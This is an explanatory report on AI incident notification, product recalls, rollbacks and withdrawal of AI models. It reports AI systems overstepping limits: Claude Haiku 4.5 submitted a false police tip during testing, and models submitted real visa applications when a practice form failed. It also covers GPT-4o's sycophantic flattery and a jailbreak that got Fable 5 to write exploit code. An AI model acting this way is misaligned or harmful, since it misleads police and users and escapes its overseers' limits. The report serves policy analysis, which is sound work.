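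Delay makes the task harder. If the deployer learns of the problem two and a half months after the update, 1,000 people have already received dangerous answers. That is out of a million who have asked about doses, assuming different people ask each month. With logs that go back only 30 days, the deployer could identify about 400 of the 1,000. The other 600 would be among 600,000 earlier users, and the deployer could no longer tell which ones they were.

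A late warning also helps less here than after a data breach. Thieves can misuse a Social Security number years after stealing it, so a notice that takes two months may still prevent the harm. An overdose usually follows the answer within hours or days. A late notice could still stop someone from reusing a saved answer. It could also tell the 20 people injured each month why they fell ill, which they would need to know to seek compensation.

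### The false police tip and the visa applications

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia Police Department website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though it had seen nothing. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant but left no name or contact details, as Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

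Anthropic said that Claude had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted by ABC News.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in the website's records.

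| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days and notification took nine, so even same-day notice would have left the police unaware for more than ten weeks. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, also argues for timing detection and notification separately. Notification after nine days would have missed a 72-hour deadline but met California's 30-day limit for breaches.

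Detection was slow in other cases too. The fourth cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic found in August, had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes the tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the break-ins the company had disclosed earlier. The police agreed that the impact was limited but credited their own safeguards, and said that an AI system posing as a witness was no less serious as a result. They have a point, since the tip did little damage only because it went to spam. A detective who believed it might have spent time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. The form had no name on it, so the police might never have learned where the tip came from.

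Anthropic's models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the company told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

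Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, though the Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves. Withholding the names seems reasonable when the company has already told the people who need to act.

Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the tip and added a check for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

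The White House demanded that AI companies disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Officials said that companies must also notify affected parties, according to Stan. Aydogan writes that the White House called this an obligation, but its statement included no penalty for ignoring it. Federal practices published a week later include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary. Neither the demand nor the practices seem to cover a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, since that is not a security incident.

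### What an AI notification duty would require

A duty to notify people about AI harms could borrow the GDPR's two thresholds. A company would tell a regulator when its system had probably put people at risk, and would also tell those people when the risk was high. In the dosing example, a dangerously high dose would meet the higher threshold, while an answer that misspelled a drug's name would meet neither. Without a threshold, people would soon receive as many AI notices as breach letters, and would probably ignore them.

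The developer would also need a duty like the data contractor's. If it discovers that the March update causes dosing errors, it has to tell the deployer, because only the deployer can reach the users. The developer of an open-weight model might have to rely on a public announcement.

The notice should be more specific than most breach letters. A useful one would quote the answer the person received, give the correct dose, describe the symptoms of an overdose and explain how to get a copy of the conversation. A notice that said only "Some users may have received inaccurate information" would give a worried parent almost nothing to act on.

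The hardest part is deciding when the deadline for notifying people should start. Breach deadlines run from discovery because a company cannot report what it does not know. But under this rule, as under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that never looks for errors never has to report any. A duty to notify would therefore work much better if companies also had to check a random sample of their AI systems' answers.

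## How product recalls work and how many products they reach

A recall is meant to get a fault out of use, while a warning leaves the faulty product in people's hands. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) defines a recall as an organisation's actions, voluntary or legally required, to keep people from using consumer goods that are unsafe or break regulations. The paper bases this definition on about 500 documents and on interviews with 25 people at companies, regulators and safety groups.

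A software update that fixes a safety defect is a recall, even though the product doesn't go back to the manufacturer. In 2021, during a federal investigation into crashes, Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in its cars without notifying the regulator. The regulator reminded Tesla that the law required it to give notice.

Recall laws generally apply to goods, not services. A staff member at the US consumer product regulator told Astvansh and colleagues that "by its very nature, a service cannot be recalled." This limit would exclude most chatbots, because people use them over the internet without owning a copy.

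### One recall from complaint to repair

The recall of the Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car made by General Motors (GM), went through all the usual stages and then had to start again.

1. **Complaints.** Anyone in the United States can report a vehicle problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By October 2020 the agency knew of three parked Bolts that had caught fire.
2. **Investigation.** NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 78,000 cars. If this first look leaves questions open, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, with tests and detailed requests for company data.
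3. **Defect finding.** In November GM decided that the battery was a safety defect and recalled about 69,000 cars, 51,000 of them in the United States. A manufacturer has five working days after such a decision to tell NHTSA.
4. **Owner notice.** The manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of telling NHTSA. It gets their current addresses from state vehicle registrations.
5. **Free remedy.** The manufacturer must repair the car, replace it or refund its value, at no charge for the first 15 years after its sale. GM first limited how far the battery could charge, and in spring 2021 it offered software to detect faulty batteries.
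6. **Progress reports.** NHTSA requires eight consecutive quarterly reports on how many vehicles the manufacturer has fixed. Until a new vehicle has the remedy, nobody may sell it.

In July 2021 GM announced a second recall, after two Bolts that already had the new software caught fire. This time it replaced battery modules, and in August it extended the recall to every Bolt it had made, about 142,000 cars. The quarterly reports would not have shown the problem, because a car counts as fixed once it has received the remedy, whether or not the remedy works.

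### Who can force a recall

Most recalls are voluntary, but companies usually know that a regulator could order one.

| | US vehicles | US consumer goods | US medical devices | EU consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NHTSA | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | FDA | National authorities |
| When the company must report | 5 working days after finding a defect | 24 hours after learning of a possible serious hazard | 10 working days after starting a fix for a health risk | Immediately |
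| Who can compel a recall | NHTSA, after an investigation and a public meeting | CPSC, after a formal hearing | FDA, if serious harm or death is likely | National authorities |
| Usual remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | Repair, replacement or refund | Correction or removal | Consumer's choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund |

The power to compel recalls matters because recalls are expensive, and the costs go beyond repairs. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, reports that most studies found that the company's share price fell after a recall, by anywhere from 0.24% to more than 17%. A few found no effect or a rise.

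Companies can delay a recall because the CPSC's process for ordering one is slow. In April 2021 the CPSC warned parents about the Peloton Tread+, a treadmill that could pull children underneath it and had killed one child. Peloton called the warning misleading and kept selling the machine. Under public pressure, it agreed to a recall 18 days later. A formal hearing would probably have taken much longer.

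### How many products get fixed

The completion rate is the share of recalled items that are repaired, returned or destroyed. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that an average of 25% of recalled vehicles were never repaired, which implies a completion rate of about 75%. For consumer goods, CPSC staff reported an overall rate of about 65% in 2017, but that included stock still in warehouses and shops. The rate was 6% for products that consumers had already taken home.

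The 6% figure exaggerates the danger because someone who hears about a faulty $10 toy may throw it away without claiming a refund, and the company has no way to count that as a correction. But the gap between the correction rates for cars and toasters is much too large for unreported disposal to explain fully.

Registration explains much of the difference in recall completion rates between cars and consumer goods. Every car has an identification number and an owner on a state register, while a shop seldom knows who bought a toaster. According to the CPSC, the rate for consumer goods rises to about 50% when the company can contact every buyer directly. Congress has required makers of cots, high chairs and similar products to include a postage-paid registration card since 2010, but parents still have to fill it in.

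Few people will pack up and post a cheap product for a small refund. A driver may have to spend half a day at a dealer to get a recalled car repaired, and an old car may have passed through several owners who never updated the register. J.D. Power, a market research company, found in 2016 that 73% of recalled vehicles from model years 2013 to 2017 had been repaired, compared with 44% of those from 2003 to 2007.

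About a third of consumers in an EU survey said they had kept using a product after seeing that it had been recalled. Since December 2024, EU rules have barred recall notices from using terms that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

### Takata airbags

The recall of Takata airbag inflators, the largest vehicle recall in US history, shows how hard it can be to reach the last owners, even when the product kills people. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made the inflators with ammonium nitrate, a chemical that becomes unstable after years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a damaged inflator could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. By September 2024, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and at least 400 injuries.

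Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars. As investigators learned more, the recalls grew to about 67 million airbag inflators in the United States, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. At the end of 2018, a court-appointed monitor reported that 16.7 million of the 50 million inflators then under recall still needed replacing. The completion rate was 67%, a little below the average for vehicles, even though the recalls had been in the news for years and manufacturers had sent people to knock on owners' doors.

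Replacement parts were scarce at first, so NHTSA ranked vehicles by age and climate and sent parts to the most dangerous ones. The agency warned in 2016 that inflators in some Hondas from 2001 to 2003 had up to a 50% chance of rupturing in a crash. But those cars were old and cheap, so their owners were among the hardest to find. Many early replacements contained the same chemical as the originals, and manufacturers later had to replace those too.

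### Tesla's Autopilot update and the Cruise recall

A manufacturer that can send software updates wirelessly avoids most of these problems. It needs no parts or appointments, and it can see which vehicles have installed the update. It still has to find a change that removes the defect.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2.03 million vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, over Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA had examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent an update that made warnings more prominent and temporarily blocked Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

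In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Tesla's Autopilot recall was adequate. It had found problems in its own tests of updated cars, and it soon listed 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Those crashes don't prove that the update failed, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many the old software would have produced over the same distance. A clearer weakness is that drivers had to switch on some of the new controls themselves and could easily switch them off. The drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are also the least likely to leave those controls on.

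The query was still open at the start of 2026, more than 20 months later. In January Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, but the change did not affect the cars under recall.

Robotaxi companies own their vehicles, so they don't have to persuade drivers to get recalled cars fixed. Cruise, which GM owned, recalled all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. The month before, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision, and the car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

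Cruise updated the software to keep a car still after such a crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would be almost impossible to rule out by driving the repaired cars for a few weeks. Cruise never properly tested the repair on the road, because GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

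### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers the best evidence on whether over-the-air fixes last. The table covers its recalls from May 2025 to November 2026.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Could hit gates and chains | 1,212 | Software first released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Could pass stopped school buses | Over 3,000 | Software, complete on 17 November 2025 |
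| May 2026 | Could drive into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on driving in bad weather |
| June 2026 | Could enter closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, from 16 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Could keep driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| November 2026 | Could stop obeying an officer's hand signals | 4,488 | Software, complete on 6 November 2026 |

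Three of these fixes existed before Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the defective software as any version older than the one released on 7 November 2024, six months before the filing. The formal recall therefore did little to repair cars, but it put the defect on the public record and committed Waymo to a remedy that NHTSA could later examine.

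Waymo can respond to a safety problem faster than any network of garages could. An empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026, and the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* records that every affected car had the interim update by then, although the final remedy was still in development.

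The school bus fix has worked less well. Waymo's cars would slow or stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drive past it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records no collisions from the fault.

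In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations it had counted came after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The violations after the fix show that it did not eliminate the fault, though it may have made violations less frequent. The recalled software first went out on 20 August 2025, so cars ran it for about three months before the fix was complete. NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. Even if the fix had halved the rate of violations, most of them could still have come afterwards because that period was longer. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

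The freeway fault also came back. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Another car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

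On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. As of 20 November, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

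Keeping the cars off freeways is a cruder fix than new software but a much more dependable one, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. Closed lanes vary in their cones, signs and layout, so a software update that handles the known cases may fail on the next. Keeping the cars off freeways also makes the service less useful, and may add some risk if people drive themselves instead. Waymo says that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is true, the recalls could still be necessary, because a product that is safe on average can have a specific dangerous fault.

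### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for medical devices that reach the market by the same route. Part of that difference may be because the FDA authorised many of the AI devices recently, so recalls that would come in their fifth or tenth year have not happened yet.

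Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning the manufacturer had not shown how well the device worked on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are similar to an existing product, which usually doesn't require a clinical trial. Missing validation plausibly contributes to recalls, since a test on patients might have exposed many of the errors before release. But publicly traded companies made about half of the AI devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or the companies may sell more of them and have more staff looking for faults.

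### What a recall of the health assistant would need

Recalls work best when five conditions hold, and a chatbot meets only some of them.

| Condition | US vehicles | The health assistant in the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| A register of where products are | Identification numbers and state records | The deployer controls the server, so it needs no register to apply a fix |
| A legal standard for a defect | An unreasonable risk to safety | None specific to AI, unless the assistant is a medical device |
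| Power to compel | NHTSA | The FDA, but only for a medical device |
| A remedy at no cost | Required by law | A server update costs users nothing |
| A check that the remedy works | Recall queries | No general duty |

A recall can reach a hosted assistant more easily than any car, but that advantage disappears if people run their own copies of an open-weight model. Withdrawing a general-purpose model also raises further problems because many products may depend on it.

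The defect standard is harder to apply to a chatbot. Even before the March update, the assistant gave 40 dangerous answers a month. If one bad answer made a chatbot defective, every chatbot would have to be recalled. A US federal appeals court addressed the same problem for vehicles in 1975, when it held that a part can be defective if it fails in normal use more than a negligible number of times. A regulator could similarly set a maximum rate of dangerous answers for the assistant. The EU's AI Act counts disabling an AI system or taking it out of service as a recall.

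Reach and effectiveness multiply. The update causes 18 extra injuries a month, so the number that continue after a fix is:

18 × (1 − share of users reached × share of the new errors removed)

The first two rows assume that the assistant is an app whose users must install the fix themselves, and they use the completion rates for vehicles and for consumer goods in people's homes. The last two rows describe a hosted service.

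| Fix | Users reached | New errors removed | Extra injuries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, at the vehicle rate | 75% | 100% | 4.5 |
| App, at the consumer-goods rate | 6% | 100% | 16.9 |
| Hosted, but the fix half works | 100% | 50% | 9 |
| Hosted, and the fix works | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A fix that removes half of the extra risk and reaches every user leaves twice as many extra injuries as one that removes all of it but reaches three-quarters of users. A regulator that looked only at completion rates would prefer the first fix, even though it prevents fewer injuries.

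Pharmacists would need to check a fairly large sample of answers to tell a partial fix from a complete one. If a fix removed only half the new errors and they checked 3,000 answers, they would have about a 19% chance of finding no dangerous ones. In 10,000 answers, they would find five or six on average, compared with one if the fix had removed all the new errors. If they rejected the fix whenever they found three or more in that larger sample, they would be wrong less than 10% of the time, whether the fix was partial or complete. Checking 10,000 answers would take about 167 hours at one minute each. If the assistant were not a medical device, no US recall law would require anyone to do this check.

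## Withdrawing or repairing a model that is already in use

When a company corrects a hosted model, the quickest corrections tend to leave the fault in the model, while the most thorough can break products that other companies have built on it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early framework for this choice. It borrows from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and lists measures ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model. It addresses catastrophic risks, but most of the measures would work equally well against wrong drug doses. The table groups the main options from mildest to strongest, with rough times.

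| Correction | What the company does | How fast it acts | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks certain questions or answers | Hours if a suitable filter exists, weeks if not | Harmless requests that look like harmful ones |
| Changed instructions | Edits the system prompt | Hours | Answers on other subjects, which use the same prompt |
| Restricted access | Bars some users or uses, or limits how much people can ask | Minutes to hours | The work of legitimate users |
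| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version | About a day for a very large service | Improvements made since, and products adjusted to the new version |
| Retraining | Trains the model further and releases the result | Weeks or longer | Potentially anything, so the company must test it all again |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model | Minutes to hours | Every product that depends on it |

Filters and revised instructions do not change the model itself, so the fault returns whenever somebody gets around them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even retraining may only steer a model away from dangerous answers it could still give.

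Companies can soften the stronger measures by exempting some customers. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer discovers that people are using its model for cyberattacks and limits how many questions users can ask per hour, but keeps full access for emergency services and other customers it has cleared in advance.

Withdrawing a model was fairly easy when few products depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model with many customers, since some might switch to a less careful competitor. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could even lead to deaths. The researchers recommend that developers include the right to make corrections in their contracts and arrange fallbacks in advance, such as an older model or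 human staff.

Users can also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Four months earlier, OpenAI had used two of these corrections on GPT-4o in quick succession. An update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

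During training, a model learns to give answers that score well on a mix of signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

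| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. OpenAI took most of that time to notice the problem. The new instructions came within hours and, according to OpenAI, removed much of the harm. The rollback took longer because engineers had to keep a very large service stable while swapping the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people.

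Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any step for people who had already acted on the model's encouragement. ChatGPT normally saves its users' conversations, so the company could at least have placed a notice in those from the affected days. The notice would have given people a reason to reconsider if they had stopped taking a medicine or quarrelled with a relative on the chatbot's advice. OpenAI promised changes only for future releases: it would test for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a launch and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

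### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The GPT-4o rollback was OpenAI's own decision. In June 2026 the US government used a law written for other purposes to force a company to withdraw two models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

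At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off all users that day. Its older models stayed available.

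The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security without giving details, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company raised several objections:

- The technique was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.
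- The vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.
- No company can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases.

Anthropic later tested the second point and found that eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. But Anthropic's own product was at stake, and its tests did not show whether the same trick could have been extended to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says it could not, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks.

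To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine programming. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

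The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms, under which Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions.

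The suspension also broke other companies' products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that used the two models to search their systems for anything that might still send requests to them, including general model names and automatic fallbacks. It warned that moving to another model might require a fresh review.

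### An export rule used as a recall law

The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had regularly done this to stop sales of computer chips to particular buyers in China, but it had never before used the power against every foreigner in the world at once.

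The order's one advantage over a recall was speed. A vehicle regulator must hold an investigation and a public meeting before it can compel a recall. If an AI model really did give attackers a powerful new weapon, they could do great damage in that time.

In other respects, an export rule fits the problem badly. It controls who may receive a product, so this one alone would have let any American, including criminals, keep using a dangerous model. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept the faulty model in service for most people in the United States. The rule also does not define a defect, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what would trigger the next order or what repair would be enough. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* complains that outsiders had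 no text to analyse and no policy to criticise.

Allied governments lost a tool they were using to protect critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the recall came at an awkward time, a week after a presidential memorandum insisted that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Cybersecurity leaders asked the administration in an open letter to reverse the order, according to Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

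Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Just Security argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, private one-off orders may be the only tool the Commerce Department has. A recall law could keep the speed of such orders by allowing an emergency suspension for a few days, after which officials would have to publish their evidence and state what would count as a repair. It could also cover harms unrelated to national security, such as the injuries caused by the health assistant in the dosing example, which no export rule would address.

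### The EU's powers over AI already in use

The EU's AI Act contains recall powers. It distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which takes it away from those who already have it. Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that October, but the recall powers depend partly on rules that do not yet apply.

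| Provision | What it provides | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | A provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers | No. It starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 79 | National authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky system that breaks the rules | Yes, but few of the rules apply yet |
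| Article 82 | Authorities can order changes to a high-risk system that obeys the rules but is still dangerous | In form, but no system is legally high-risk yet |
| Article 93 | The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Yes |

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 79* gives a company at most 15 working days to comply. If the company does not, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. But the authority must first find that the system both presents a risk and breaks the Act. Until the high-risk rules begin, the rules a system could break are mainly the Act's outright prohibitions and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A health assistant that discloses it is a chatbot but recommends ten times the right dose would probably not violate either set of rules.

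The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82* would fill that gap for high-risk systems, since it lets authorities act against a dangerous system even if it complies with the Act. But the assistant is probably not a high-risk system.

The power over general-purpose models is broader. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead. This power is the closest thing to a recall law for models such as Fable 5, but regulators have had it for only four months.

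The EU's July amendments give its AI Office similar powers over an AI system when one company makes both the system and the model it is built on. The office can inspect premises, order the company to keep data, and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. An order to keep data could preserve conversation logs if it arrives before the company deletes them.

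### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these powers can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The copies run without contacting the developer, which usually has no list of who has them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because most of the restrictions could not be enforced on them.

Open-weight copies can also make a hosted model harder to protect. The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which attackers use a leaked model to invent jailbreaks for a stronger hosted one. The hosted model's owner never controlled the leaked model and can't block the jailbreaks fast enough, so it has to shut down its own product.

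The first of three weaker measures is delisting, in which a site that distributes models removes the faulty one. This makes the model harder to find but seldom eliminates it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people. By July, Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000 such models, many re-uploaded from Civitai, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

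The developer can also publish a warning and a corrected version. Some developers ask for a name and email address before a download, which gives them a partial list of people to warn. Experience with ordinary software suggests that many users would not act on a warning. In December 2021, engineers learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in many programs, and a corrected version was available almost at once. Nearly two years later, the software company Sonatype found that almost a quarter of new Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

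The most promising measure is to put duties on the companies that run the copies. Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host or an app, and a regulator can find those businesses even if it cannot find every download. The regulator could require them to stop serving a version with a known dangerous fault. That would protect most ordinary users of a health assistant, but it would do little about a criminal running a private copy.

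EU law has begun to take account of how an AI system was released. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build in safeguards before release, while they still control the only copy.

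### Removing what a model has learned

A company may want to keep a model but remove something from it, such as a person's private data or instructions for making a weapon. It cannot simply delete the information, because the model stores each fact across many parameters that also contribute to other facts.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The sure way is to train it again without the data, which for a large model can take months and be very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper method. A developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part containing it. Because the data must be split before training, this method cannot be applied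 to today's large chatbots, which are single models already trained on all their data together.

Developers therefore use approximate methods. A common one trains the model a little further to lower this total:

(error on the data to keep) − λ × (error on the data to forget)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too small, the model keeps the knowledge, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else.

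A model that has been made to unlearn a subject may fail every question about it and still contain the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which nobody could guess from the ones used in retraining, so the knowledge must still have been in the models after unlearning.

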